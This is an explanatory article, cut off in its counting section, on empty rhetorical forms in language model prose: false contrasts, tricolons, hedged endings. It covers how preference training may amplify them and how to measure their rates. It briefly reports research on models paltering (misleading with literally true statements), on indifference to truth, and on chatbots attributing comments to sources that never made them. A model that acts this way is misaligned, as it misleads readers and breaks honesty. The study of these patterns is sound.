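# Empty rhetorical forms in language model output: how to find them, measure what they say, and test whether training rewards them

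## What an empty form is and how language models learn to write

An empty form is an instance of a rhetorical construction that signals insight or reasoning but that an editor could delete without losing a claim or a step of an argument. People have always written them, but lately readers complain about them mostly in text from large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have begun to count them, test how readers react to them, and look for their origin in how developers train the models.

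Here is an invented answer, in the manner of such an assistant, to a parish council that has asked whether its library should open on Sundays:

> Opening on Sundays is not about unlocking a door, it is about opening up a community. A Sunday library would be a warm, welcoming and inviting space for local people. There are real benefits and real challenges on both sides, and the right decision will ultimately depend on the library's own circumstances.

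A plain rewrite takes 23 words where the original took 52:

> A Sunday library would be pleasant and might bring people together. It has advantages and drawbacks, so the decision depends on the library.

The council knew all of this before it asked. The opening sentence is a false contrast, which makes a point by rejecting a view that nobody in the context holds. No councillor thinks the proposal concerns a door. The adjectives form a tricolon, three grammatically parallel items in a row, and these three mean nearly the same thing. The ending is a hedged synthesis, which balances the positions until no definite claim remains. The whole paragraph would still work if "swimming pool" replaced "library", which suggests that it contains little specific to libraries. An answer such as "two extra shifts a week would cost about what you now spend on new books" might be wrong, but the council could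 check it and act on it.

### Frequency, emptiness and authorship

People who complain about this kind of prose tend to conflate how often a form occurs in a body of text, whether a given use of it is empty, and whether a machine wrote the text. In the data, these three properties don't always occur together.

A phrase's frequency doesn't show how often it is empty. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted "rather than" in research papers on language processing. The rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.993 in 2026. Two of the researchers then labelled individual uses without knowing which year each came from, and marked only about one in ten of the 2026 uses as annoying. Annoyance is a looser notion than emptiness, and the two seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, but it would still be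 hard to read those figures as a sevenfold rise in empty sentences. The higher rate does make readers more likely to meet a bad use. A 2026 paper contains the phrase eight times on average, and the team estimated that about half of the papers contain at least one use that annoys a given reader.

People write empty forms too. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) sorted uses of the Mandarin construction for "not X, but Y" by whether the context called for the correction. Of 307 uses by commercial models, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, compared with 33.3% of human uses. The human sample had only 33 cases, so the human figure is only a rough estimate.

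Not all language models have this habit. Zamaraeva's team had several models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 papers published in 2019. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less than the 0.11 in the original human-written papers. GPT-6-sol, a much newer model, used it 1.98 times per 1,000 words.

So a count is a poor guide to who wrote a particular text, and Peng and colleagues warn against using their figures this way. They found 0.94 occurrences per 10,000 characters in human writing and between 2.4 and 8.7 in the commercial models' output. At those rates, a 1,000-character student essay would contain, on average, about 0.1 occurrences if a person wrote it and 0.2 to 0.9 if a model did, so a teacher who finds one learns very little about who wrote the essay.

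### Empty sentences that are true

To call a sentence empty, we need some idea of what it should have contained. In *Logic and Conversation*, Paul Grice (1975) treated talk as a cooperative activity in which each party expects the other to follow certain maxims. The most relevant here are his maxims of quantity and quality. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compares this to repairing a car, where if I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. Quality means not saying what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

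The library answer fails on quantity because the council needed information and got almost none. Quality is a separate matter, and *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) illustrates it well with two sentences. In the first, some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair one kind of memory. In the second, sleep loss "without question" impairs attention, corrupts memory and destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. The second sentence has plenty of content, but no single body of evidence could support that much, so deleting words for economy would not fix the problem.

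Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, because surplus information might only waste time. But he also saw that it may mislead hearers, who assume it has some point and look for it. The false contrast fits this description fairly well, since a councillor who reads that Sunday opening "is not about unlocking a door" may reasonably look for someone who claimed it was.

This also explains how an empty sentence can be true. Sunday opening really is not about unlocking a door, but the sentence falsely implies that somebody thought it was. Grice distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it, and noted that the first can be true while the second is false. If a council member had just argued that the plan needs only a caretaker with a key, the same sentence would be a reply to that argument and would no longer be empty in this respect.

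"War is war" is true whatever happens in the world, and Grice called such remarks totally noninformative at the level of what is said. They can still convey something if the hearer can work out why the speaker chose that particular tautology. A test for emptiness based only on literal meaning would count them as empty even then.

A claim is the smallest statement in a text that can be true or false by itself. Informativeness is how much a claim adds to what a specified reader already knew or had just been told. Another of Bakhshi's examples shows why the reader has to be specified. A sentence from a model-written policy report lists six fields, from hiring to educational assessment, and then uses three weighty adjectives to describe the questions that algorithms raise there. Bakhshi reduces it to the proposition that algorithmic systems raise questions about equity, which any reader already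 accepts. That seems right for a specialist, but a reader who had never connected algorithms with credit scoring would learn something from the list, though nothing from the adjectives.

Grice assumed a speaker who is trying to inform, but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, described a speaker who isn't. His example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance. The orator wants the audience to think he is a patriot and doesn't care what they come to believe about American history, so he isn't lying. Frankfurt considered this indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit, and wrote that the product "need not be false". The New Republic's review of the book includes a simple test, which is whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it had been false.

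Indifference to the truth and emptiness overlap, but an indifferent speaker can make detailed, checkable claims that happen to be wrong, and a sincere speaker can ramble. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in language models. Their index of indifference is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement being true and whether the model asserts it. An honest model and a consistent liar both score near 0, while a model whose assertions are unrelated to its own probabilities scores near 1. They treated emptiness as a category of wording called "empty rhetoric". Their example is a tricolon describing a red car that combines "style, charm, and adventure".

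They also tested how each kind of wording affected people's choices in a simulated marketplace. Paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, led to clearly worse choices, while empty rhetoric had no measurable effect. This is only one shopping task, but it suggests that empty forms ordinarily waste the reader's time and attention, and that deception is a different and worse problem.

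Frankfurt's account depends on the speaker's state of mind, and whether a language model has that kind of state of mind is disputed. For judging a given sentence, it is more practical to ask, as Grice does, what the reader needed. Frankfurt's account is useful for understanding training, because a developer can reward text for the impression it makes. A model trained that way may end up writing like Frankfurt's orator, whether or not it has the orator's intentions.

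### How an assistant learns to write

Developers build an assistant in stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network reads a huge collection of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. If given the council's question, it may well add four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Its training text also includes sermons and advertisements, so it can produce the rhetorical forms before any later stage of training.

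Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on requests paired with good answers, so the model learns to answer in the same way. Only about 40 people, most of them English speakers, supplied the human feedback for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method others followed.

Language models are next trained on preference data, pairs of responses to the same prompt labeled to show which one a person or, now often, a model preferred. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the data for OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish their training recipe. A fixed heuristic produced 125,000 of the pairs. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected responses from the output of 23 open models. Another 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.

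*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference pair may not show how strong the preference was. It also leaves out the reason, so if a rater prefers an answer for its facts, its phrasing gets the same credit. Each pair also covers only one exchange. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that this matters a good deal for contrasts, since a rater can credit one that sounds careful in a single response without seeing how often the model repeats the form in others.

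Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem: infer a hidden reward from noisy choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If response A has reward a and response B has reward b, then

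P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference, so equal rewards give a probability of one half. Suppose A is an answer with a false contrast, B is the same answer without it, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 1.0. The difference is 0.2, so the formula gives a probability of 0.55 that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

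Preference optimisation changes the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the classic method, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to update the assistant's weights. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, also with a limit on drift.

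The penalty leaves room for a small preference to grow into a large habit, and the mathematics is short. Let β be the strength of the penalty. The training aims to maximise, on average,

reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / reference probability of the answer)

and at the maximum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). For the two library answers, the odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1 that is e², about 7.4. If the assistant used to write the contrast 10% of the time, it would now write it 45% of the time, on the strength of a preference that raters themselves would barely notice. The numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the maximum, on answers that differ in many ways at once. But the amplification is a general property of the method.

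The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes this stage as replacing the learned judge with a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact match with the known solution. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition with rewards only for correct answers and correct format. Such a program can't score answers to the council's question, and even in mathematics it gives the same score whatever prose surrounds the solution.

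OLMo 3 and its relative Tülu 3 went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Commercial developers repeat and mix these stages, adding new preference data as they go. Even a small amount of this training can change how a model writes. For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining.

The library calculation leaves three questions open for any real assistant. Which forms does it overuse, compared with people writing in the same genre? Does anything reward those forms, whether raters, the models that stand in for raters, or something earlier in training? How can a developer measure the content of an answer, so that training against "not X, it is Y" does not also remove sentences that correct real mistakes?

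## The main forms, and when each one says something

Roman teachers of oratory had names for most of these forms, taught students when to use them, and complained that speakers overused them. Each form leads the reader to expect something specific. For instance, readers expect a contrast to make a correction and a hedge to limit the claim. A use is empty when nothing in the sentence meets that expectation.

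Two recent catalogues cover the same forms in machine text. Volunteer editors compiled Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* to help one another find undisclosed chatbot prose, and illustrated it with passages from real articles and drafts. They warn that the same features appear in human editorials, blogs and fan fiction, and that removing only the features may hide a deeper problem. Hicks (2025), in *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, copied the part of Wikipedia's list on language and tone as a checklist that undergraduates could use to find shallow analysis in their own essays.

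Bakhshi's catalogue is more systematic. It has 20 markers, which cover rhetorical devices, signs of uncertainty and the overall shape of an argument.

| Group | Markers |
|---|---|
| Devices within a sentence | tricolon; anaphora (successive clauses open with the same words); chiasmus (an AB-BA reversal); rhetorical question; closing aphorism |
| Devices across an argument | self-correction with "or rather"; numbered list; auxesis (items in rising order of intensity) |
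| Devices across a whole text | sudden reversal; an expectation that the writer sets up, breaks and then resolves |
| Genuine signs of uncertainty | modal verbs such as "may"; adverbs such as "probably"; phrases that limit the basis of a claim, such as "judging by"; phrases that name the kind of evidence, such as "we measured" |
| Performed hesitancy | stock phrases about complexity; appeals to an unspecified condition or perspective |
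| Shape of the argument | open question at the end; synthesis into one conclusion; a conclusion the argument has not earned; a long chain of ifs |

### Contrast

A contrast names two things and sets one aside. The common templates are "not X but Y", "X, not Y", "X rather than Y" and the split version, "This is not X. It is Y." Each leads the reader to expect that someone in the context believes the rejected alternative or would be likely to assume it. In "not just X but Y", however, X stays true and the reader expects Y to go beyond it.

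If a councillor has argued against Sunday opening because of the heating bill, "The main cost is staff, not heating" corrects the councillor's belief, and the council learns where to look for savings. The sentence about unlocking a door has much the same grammar, but there is no such belief to correct. A reader can tell the two apart by asking who in this context believes the rejected alternative or might propose it.

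"Not just X but Y" is informative when Y is a further fact, and empty when Y is only a grander name for X. "The leak damaged not just the carpet but the wiring" reports further damage. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the journalist Alex Mahadevan gives "AI in journalism isn't just a tool, it's a revolution" as typical of ChatGPT. An editor can't learn from the word "revolution" what has changed in any newsroom, so there is nothing to confirm or dispute.

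The second half of a contrast can be empty even when the first half is sound. Wikipedia's guide quotes an article that calls a self-portrait by the artist Yayoi Kusama "not a mirror but a portal" and adds that the picture reinvents the self rather than representing it. Many people think a self-portrait represents the painter, so the first half rejects a view that people actually hold. But the view offered in its place is too vague to check against the painting.

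Another of the guide's examples has more content than its phrasing suggests. In a debate over deleting an article on Northern English nationalism, a contributor pointed out that Wikipedia keeps pages on Cornish nationalism and Yorkshire separatism, and concluded that this was "not just a sourcing issue" but a systemic bias. The wording sounds like a chatbot's, but the contributor supported the accusation with a comparison, and other editors could answer it.

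Modern writers disagree about which classical figure the contrast descends from. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, identifies it with epanorthosis (Greek for roughly "a further straightening"; *correctio* in Latin), in which speakers correct something they have just said. Boggia's model case comes from Cicero's attack on Catiline, a senator who was plotting against the Roman state: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." The correction works because it adds a fact. Catiline's presence in the Senate is more outrageous than his being alive, and the audience could see him there.

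According to Boggia, the first-century Roman teacher Quintilian described how a speaker could stage a correction by pretending to regret their own words, which makes the speech seem unprepared and the speaker less calculating. In 1827, the French rhetorician Pierre Fontanier separated correction, which he treated as a matter of style, from epanorthosis, which he defined as a figure of thought in which speakers return to what they have said to strengthen it, soften it or take it back. Boggia relies on this distinction because an operation on thoughts can be studied in any text, whether or not the author intended it.

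The typical chatbot contrast fits Fontanier's definition badly. The writer of "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" never called it a course, so there is no earlier statement to return to. Quintilian's *Institutio Oratoria* (in the 1920 translation) has a closer precedent under the heading of anticipation, which means answering an objection before anyone raises it. Quintilian's example comes from a lost work of Cicero: "that was not a punishment, but merely a prevention of crime". The speaker expects the audience to think of the word "punishment" and argues for a different word first. On this view, a false contrast answers an objection that nobody was going to make.

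Bakhshi and Boggia use the name *correctio* for different constructions, so their results are compatible. Bakhshi's category covers only explicit self-corrections such as "or rather", which models used less than human experts did. Boggia counted "not X but Y" and related forms, and found that models overuse them in speeches.

Bakhshi also describes "or rather" as a performance of care without real revision, but the catalogue's example is a fairly good sentence: "The data support the hypothesis—or rather, are consistent with it under one interpretation." A writer who only wanted accuracy could have deleted the first version. Keeping it warns readers against the overstatement, which is useful if they were about to make it.

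#### Live beliefs, straw men and disavowals

Zamaraeva and colleagues counted a rejected alternative in a research paper as a straw man if no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend it. This covers absolute claims, outright errors and naive simplifications that nobody uses any more, but not existing methods, common defaults or design choices, which a reader might really assume. The uses that irritated their annotators included rejections of "absolute guarantees of model logic" and "circular validation".

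This definition works well for choices but less well for findings. No researcher would defend overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data that don't hold elsewhere, but a reader may well suspect that it produced a good result. "The gain comes from the new method rather than from overfitting" therefore addresses a real doubt, even though it rejects something nobody would defend. We can test a contrast about a choice by asking whether anyone would pick the alternative, but for a finding we need to ask whether the alternative might be true. If it might, the writer should give evidence against it, such as the same gain on data collected later.

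In a disavowal, writers clarify the status of their own claim, usually by declining a stronger version, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Zamaraeva's team also included cases where writers reject a description that understates their work, such as "a general method rather than one calibration procedure". The form leads readers to expect a warning against a likely misreading.

A report to the parish council might include the sentence "The figure of 30 visitors is a guess from one Saturday in June rather than a forecast." Readers tend to take numbers in reports as forecasts, so they need the warning, and the sentence also gives the source of the guess. "This report is a starting point for discussion rather than the final word" is unnecessary, because nobody expects the final word from a report to a parish council. A disavowal is useful when readers would otherwise assume the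 stronger claim.

Even accurate disavowals can tire readers. They annoyed one of the study's two annotators far more often than other uses of "rather than" did. The team also found more of them in papers that models had revised after a critical review, as one would expect if the models responded to complaints about overclaiming by adding disclaimers. A single disclaimer can look careful, but if a paper attaches one to every claim, readers have to keep track of many claims the authors never made, when one paragraph on limitations would have told them the same.

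Writers sometimes use a contrast to admit that the option they rejected would have been better in some respects, as in "The design is intentionally diagnostic rather than a complete simulation of deployment". Such contrasts seldom annoyed either annotator. Readers learn what the writers gave up, and writers have little reason to invent such a limitation.

### Tricolon

A tricolon has the template "A, B and C" and leads the reader to expect three separate things that together cover the subject. In Bakhshi's definition, that sense of completeness comes from the symmetry of the wording, so a writer can produce it whether or not the items cover the subject.

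The catalogue's example is a hypothesis that is "parsimonious, falsifiable, and empirically grounded". A hypothesis can lack any one of these qualities and still have the other two. A simple hypothesis may be impossible to test, and a testable one may have no evidence behind it yet. By contrast, it is hard to imagine a warm and welcoming library that is not inviting. So the first test of a tricolon is whether one item could be false while the other two are true.

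Repetition alone doesn't show that a phrase is empty. Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people" uses the same noun three times, but each preposition makes a different claim. A king might govern for the people's benefit without giving them any part in government.

Some lists pass this test and still tell the reader very little. Wikipedia's guide quotes a draft article about a marketing conference that features "keynote sessions, panel discussions, and networking opportunities". These are three different things, and a conference could have the first without the second, but anyone who knows that the event is a conference would have guessed all three. A second test is therefore whether the reader could have written the list from the noun alone. "A crèche and sign-language interpreters" would pass with only two items, because the reader wouldn't have guessed them. The guide's editors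 think models use threes to make a superficial analysis look more comprehensive.

The form can also lead writers to fill the third slot with a claim they can't support. A report might call the library's Sunday trial "cheap, popular and transformative". The council can check the first two words against the accounts and the visitor numbers. The third is the largest claim, and it seems to have been added for rhythm. Deleting it would make the sentence shorter and more accurate.

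Near-synonyms have a legitimate use, which Quintilian described as a kind of amplification. He accepted piling up words with the same meaning as well as piling up different things. His example of the first is Cicero's attack on Tubero, who was prosecuting a man for opposing Caesar although he himself had fought against Caesar at Pharsalus. Cicero asks what Tubero's sword was doing on that battlefield, whose body its point was aimed at, what his weapons meant, and where his thoughts and eyes were directed. Quintilian notes that all these details refer to one thing. The repetition keeps the court's attention on a fact Tubero would have liked it to forget.

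Emphasis of this kind is useful only when the audience might otherwise overlook the point. Three adjectives for how pleasant the library would be emphasise something that nobody was likely to miss or dispute, and the case for Sunday opening doesn't depend on it.

### Hedged synthesis

A hedged synthesis follows the template "There are good arguments on both sides, and the answer ultimately depends on the circumstances" and usually comes at the end of an answer. Readers expect the writer to have weighed the arguments and found out how far the evidence goes.

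Sometimes the answer depends on circumstances, and a good synthesis specifies which ones. "Sunday opening is worth trying if volunteers can cover the desk, because staff are most of the cost. If you would have to pay two people, the same money would buy more hours on weekday evenings." This advice is conditional, but the council can find out which case it is in. A synthesis should make clear what the reader would have to learn to settle the answer, which the ending of the sample answer about the library doesn't do.

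Bakhshi distinguishes genuine signs of uncertainty from performed ones. A genuine sign ties the doubt to some evidence or shows how strong the claim is. "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy" does both, because "judging by the biopsy results" identifies the evidence and "may" shows the claim's strength. A doctor who distrusts the biopsy therefore knows to doubt the claim about therapy.

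Performed hesitancy is wording that sounds uncertain or nuanced without specifying what is uncertain or why. Bakhshi divides it into two kinds. Complexity tokens are stock phrases that call a subject difficult without explaining the difficulty, as when a writer describes the link between mind and brain as "deeply nuanced" and adds only that nobody should expect a simple answer. Meta-epistemic gestures refer to a condition or point of view without specifying it. For example, "From a certain perspective, free will and determinism are compatible" doesn't identify the perspective or give a reason to adopt it.

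The distinction is sound, but a reader can't tell from the wording alone which side of it a sentence falls on. "This may have important implications" contains a modal verb, which Bakhshi lists among the genuine markers, yet it commits the writer to almost nothing. The catalogue lists "It depends on how one defines causation" as a performed gesture, but that sentence would be a good opening for a paragraph that gave two definitions and showed that they lead to different verdicts. Bakhshi acknowledges that the catalogue covers surface markers and leaves the underlying states of knowledge to close reading. In practice, a reader has to look at the next sentence or two before judging a hedge.

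This form also has a Roman precedent. Quintilian observed that hesitation "may lend an impression of truth" when a speaker pretends not to know where to begin or what to leave out. He quotes Cicero's defence of Cluentius, in which Cicero pretends to wonder whether he should deny the rumour that someone had bribed a jury. The trick works because real hesitation usually means a speaker is being careful, and listeners have learned to trust it.

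Wikipedia's editors describe a formulaic ending that begins with "Despite its" and some praise, says that the subject "faces challenges", and closes on a hopeful note about the future. Their examples include articles on a district of Chennai, an Afghan television station and the Panama Canal. The Panama Canal article ended by suggesting that investment in technology "could enhance the canal's efficiency", which could be said of any canal. An article on hydrocarbon economies contained the words "This section would speculate on potential developments", apparently because the writer had pasted in the template without filling it in. The editors add that they object to the formula, not to discussing a subject's difficulties. A sentence stating how much a drought had cut the number of ships crossing Panama each day would describe a specific difficulty and be easy to check.

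Ending on an open question is a related form. Bakhshi calls it an aporetic endpoint, after the Greek word for being at a loss, and found it more often in essays by models than in essays by people. One of the catalogue's examples does this well. The reader learns that dark matter may consist of one of two kinds of particle, and that present detectors are not sensitive enough to decide between them. "Whether machines can truly understand remains an open question" includes neither the possible answers nor what prevents a choice between them, and a writer could add it to an essay without having looked into the matter.

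Bakhshi's "synthetic closure" is an ending that combines several lines of evidence into one definite conclusion, for example that fossils, genes and geography together show when two populations separated. Despite the similar name, it is nearly the opposite of a hedged synthesis. Both may begin with "taken together", so a search for that phrase would return both.

### Aphorisms, lists, trailing clauses, questions and announcements

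The closing aphorism is a short general statement at the end of a paragraph, such as Bakhshi's "Form without warrant is persuasion without truth." It contains no names, dates or conditions, and it suggests that the argument has established something general. Quintilian complained that speakers of his day wanted to end every passage this way, though there were "not enough striking reflexions in the world" to do so. He wrote that the result was a string of tiny epigrams with little connection to the subject.

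Quintilian had no objection to a close that follows from what came before. His example is Cicero telling Tubero that he must confess his own offence before he accuses Ligarius, the defendant. That sentence would not fit another speech, because it depends on what Tubero did. You can test an aphorism by putting it at the end of a different argument. If it fits equally well there, it probably follows from neither. Quintilian also warned that speakers use such maxims as though they were unquestionably true, so a good one may still need a reason or an example.

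A numbered list follows the template "There are three reasons for this", and the number leads the reader to expect that the writer has counted them all. Bakhshi includes this impression of full coverage in the definition. "The grant has three conditions" meets this expectation, because the funder's letter contains three and the reader can check. "Three factors drive the result", the catalogue's example, is a stronger claim than it appears, because it implies that no fourth factor matters. A reader can judge such a list by asking why it stops where it does.

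Chatbots also often give each item a bold label and a colon. Wikipedia's guide reproduces one such list about an American hydrogen bomb project. Its ten headings include "Key Takeaways" and "Questions to Consider", which are typical of a handout and give no information about the project.

The trailing "-ing" clause attaches a comment to the end of a factual sentence, as in "X happened, highlighting the importance of Y". Readers expect the clause to give a consequence, and "The pump failed overnight, flooding the reading room" gives one that somebody could check. Wikipedia's guide quotes an article that says the Statistical Institute of Catalonia was founded in 1989, "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". It also quotes one that says an Algerian town has a population of about 57,000, "creating a lively community within its borders", though a census can't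 show whether a town is lively.

A reader can separate the two kinds by turning the clause into its own sentence and asking what evidence would support it. "The pump flooded the reading room" passes this test. "This was a pivotal moment in regional statistics" would need a historian who has argued it, and the guide's editors treat such comments as unattributed opinion. They add that newer chatbots sometimes attribute the comment to a named source that never made it. Alex Reinhart, one of the researchers who compared human and machine grammar, says in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that an earlier GPT model used present participles, the verb form behind this pattern, about five times as often as people do.

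The guide's editors suggest that models write these inflated comments because they tend to produce statements that are common in their training text, and specific facts are rare by nature. So "inventor of the first train-coupling device" may become "a revolutionary titan of industry", which makes the subject sound more important but leaves out why they were important. The editors are experienced readers who haven't tested this explanation, but it describes the trailing clause rather well.

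A rhetorical question makes an assertion in the form of a question. The writer expects readers to supply the answer and so agree with it. "Who would lend a ladder to a man he had just seen break a window?" puts the reader in the position of the lender, and the answer, "no one", is a premise the argument can use. Quintilian thought "Is it so bitter, then, to die?" more vigorous than the statement "Death is not bitter", though the two make the same claim.

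An empty rhetorical question is usually one that only the writer would ask, such as "So what does this mean for libraries?", followed at once by the answer. Deleting it loses nothing, unless the text is so hard to follow that readers need the question to know the subject has changed. A useful test is whether the reader's own answer would add a premise. Models used fewer rhetorical questions than people did in Bakhshi's essays, so a device can be misused without being a habit of models.

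Announced reasoning tells the reader that reasoning is about to follow, with phrases such as "The key insight is", "Let us break this down" and "Here is where it gets interesting". Quintilian called the respectable version preparation, in which speakers explain why they are about to do something. For example, "I will first work out the cost of one Sunday, because the later options are all multiples of it" gives a reason for the order and lets a reader who only wants the total skip ahead. In contrast, "The key insight is that libraries are about people" introduces a claim that isn't an insight. The test is to delete the announcement and check whether what remains is a step that the argument uses.

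Boggia discusses a complication for language models. Models answer many questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, and in those steps they produce phrases like "Wait, that's not right, let me recompute." Such a phrase becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words, so it may redirect the calculation even if it gives a reader no information. Boggia also cites work by Huang and colleagues showing that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without some outside signal, and can make a right answer worse. In the finished answer the calculation is over, so the phrase can no longer redirect it.

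### Emphasis, memory and genre

An editor could delete the second half of the medicine label "Take with food, not on an empty stomach" without losing a claim, but it isn't an empty form. The definition also requires wording that signals insight or reasoning, and this wording signals neither. The second half repeats an instruction that patients forget, in terms of the mistake they are likely to make.

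People remember patterned wording, such as contrast and repetition, more easily than loose wording, which is why so many proverbs rhyme or balance one half against the other. This helps most in speech, because listeners can't go back over what they heard. An argument may also need a contrast to rule out something readers already believe. If most readers believe that stress causes ulcers, a doctor who writes only that bacteria cause them leaves those readers to work out whether stress causes them too. "Most ulcers come from a bacterial infection, not from stress" rejects the old belief and supplies the new one.

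Boggia concludes from cases like these that developers should not try to remove the contrast altogether. The right amount depends on the genre, since an emphatic correction that suits a keynote speech would grate in a hospital discharge summary. Boggia proposes the human rate for each genre as the target. Boggia also suggests rewriting "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" as "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change". The rewrite is plainer and shows that the first sentence of the original was false, since the speaker is a consultant.

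The human rate is a sensible first target for a whole model, and it leaves room for the corrections that readers need. It is less useful for judging a single text. People write unneeded contrasts too, as Peng and colleagues found in Mandarin, so a model could match the human rate and still put its contrasts in the wrong places. An editor who finds a contrast in a council report has to ask whether anyone on the council believed the claim it rejects.

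## Counting the forms in a body of text

Small choices about what to count can change the measured human rate for a genre severalfold. Researchers usually choose a pattern, search for candidates, check how many are genuine, divide that number by the amount of text, and compare the result with human writing of the same genre.

### From a pattern to a rate

Suppose you want to know how often "not X but Y" appears in council reports. The easiest way to find candidates is a regular expression, which is a search pattern with wildcards. The expression `not .{1,40} but` finds the word "not", then up to 40 characters, then "but". It catches "The main cost is not heating but staff". It also catches "The pump did not start, but the reading room stayed dry", which doesn't reject one thing in favour of another. It misses "This is not a course. It is a journey" because that has no "but".

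A parser, a program that labels the grammar of a sentence, works better for forms with fixed grammar but no fixed words. It can find three adjectives in a row, but it can't detect whether they mean the same thing. Performed hesitancy has neither fixed words nor fixed grammar, so Bakhshi had a language model label each sentence.

Some phrases make poor patterns with any tool. Zamaraeva and colleagues dropped "in contrast" because it usually links a sentence to the one before, often without rejecting anything. In their spot check, four of five matches from 2019 papers were real contrasts, but none of the five from 2026 were. A raw count of the phrase could therefore have shown a trend that didn't exist.

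The next step is to estimate two error rates. Precision is the share of matches that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine uses that the search finds. Together they give

corrected rate = raw rate × precision / recall

Suppose the search finds 300 matches in 200,000 words of council reports, or 1.5 per 1,000 words. You read 50 of the matches and judge 30 genuine, so precision is 0.6. You also read 20,000 words from start to finish and find 25 genuine uses. The search caught 20 of them, so recall is 0.8. The corrected rate is 1.5 × 0.6 / 0.8, or about 1.1 per 1,000 words.

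Judging a match can be hard. When two people labelled candidates for Boggia's Italian detector, they agreed on only 66%. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Recall takes more work to estimate because someone has to read a lot of text that contains no examples. Zamaraeva's team didn't estimate it. If recall is the same in two bodies of text, it cancels out when you compare them, but it may well differ. Boggia's detector found 52% of the genuine corrections overall but only one of seven in transcribed speech. The Italian speakers mostly marked their corrections with words such as *cioè* ("that is"), which the detector didn't look for.

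Dividing counts by length matters because the texts being compared may differ in length. In Zamaraeva's data, the average number of "rather than"s per paper rose from 0.65 to 8.0, about twelvefold. But the average paper was also 67% longer, largely because the 2019 collection contains many more short papers, and the rate per 1,000 words rose only sevenfold. Words were a safer unit than sentences because the program that extracted text from the 2019 PDFs ran the cells of whole tables together, which made some "sentences" enormous.

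The last step is the comparison with people, and the genre has to match. In Boggia's human samples, emphatic contrasts ranged from 1.2 per 10,000 words in encyclopedia articles to 17.2 in argumentative essays. A model that wrote exactly like a human essayist would seem to overuse contrasts fourteenfold if the baseline were an encyclopedia. Alex Reinhart's team matched genres by prompting models with extracts from human writing such as TV scripts and academic articles, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*

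The human text also has to predate the widespread use of AI for writing, because the current web is a poor guide to how people write. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by Graphite, a digital marketing agency, that AI has written most of the text in about half of new online articles.

### Contrasts in research papers

Zamaraeva's team compared 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from January to September 2026. The older papers came from the ACL Anthology, an archive of conference and workshop papers on language processing. The newer ones were preprints whose authors named one of the main conferences in the field and used its style file. The team removed references and appendices, searched the remaining text with regular expressions, and had GPT-6-sol judge 50 random matches for each pattern and period.

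The rates below are raw matches per 1,000 words. The last column is the 2026 rate divided by the 2019 rate, after multiplying each by its precision.

| Pattern | 2019 | 2026 | Precision, 2019 / 2026 | Raw change | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 | 100% / 100% | ×7.4 | ×7.4 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 | 100% / 98% | ×0.6 | ×0.6 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 | 0.007 | 100% / 100% | ×0.3 | ×0.3 |
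| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 | 58% / 84% | ×1.3 | ×1.9 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 | 38% / 94% | ×4.1 | ×10 |
| not only X but Y | 0.079 | 0.119 | 100% / 98% | ×1.5 | ×1.5 |

The correction matters most for "X, not Y". Its raw rate rose about fourfold, but most of the 2019 matches were accidental, such as a comma that happened to come before "not". Genuine uses rose about tenfold, from 0.049 × 0.38 = 0.019 to 0.201 × 0.94 = 0.189 per 1,000 words.

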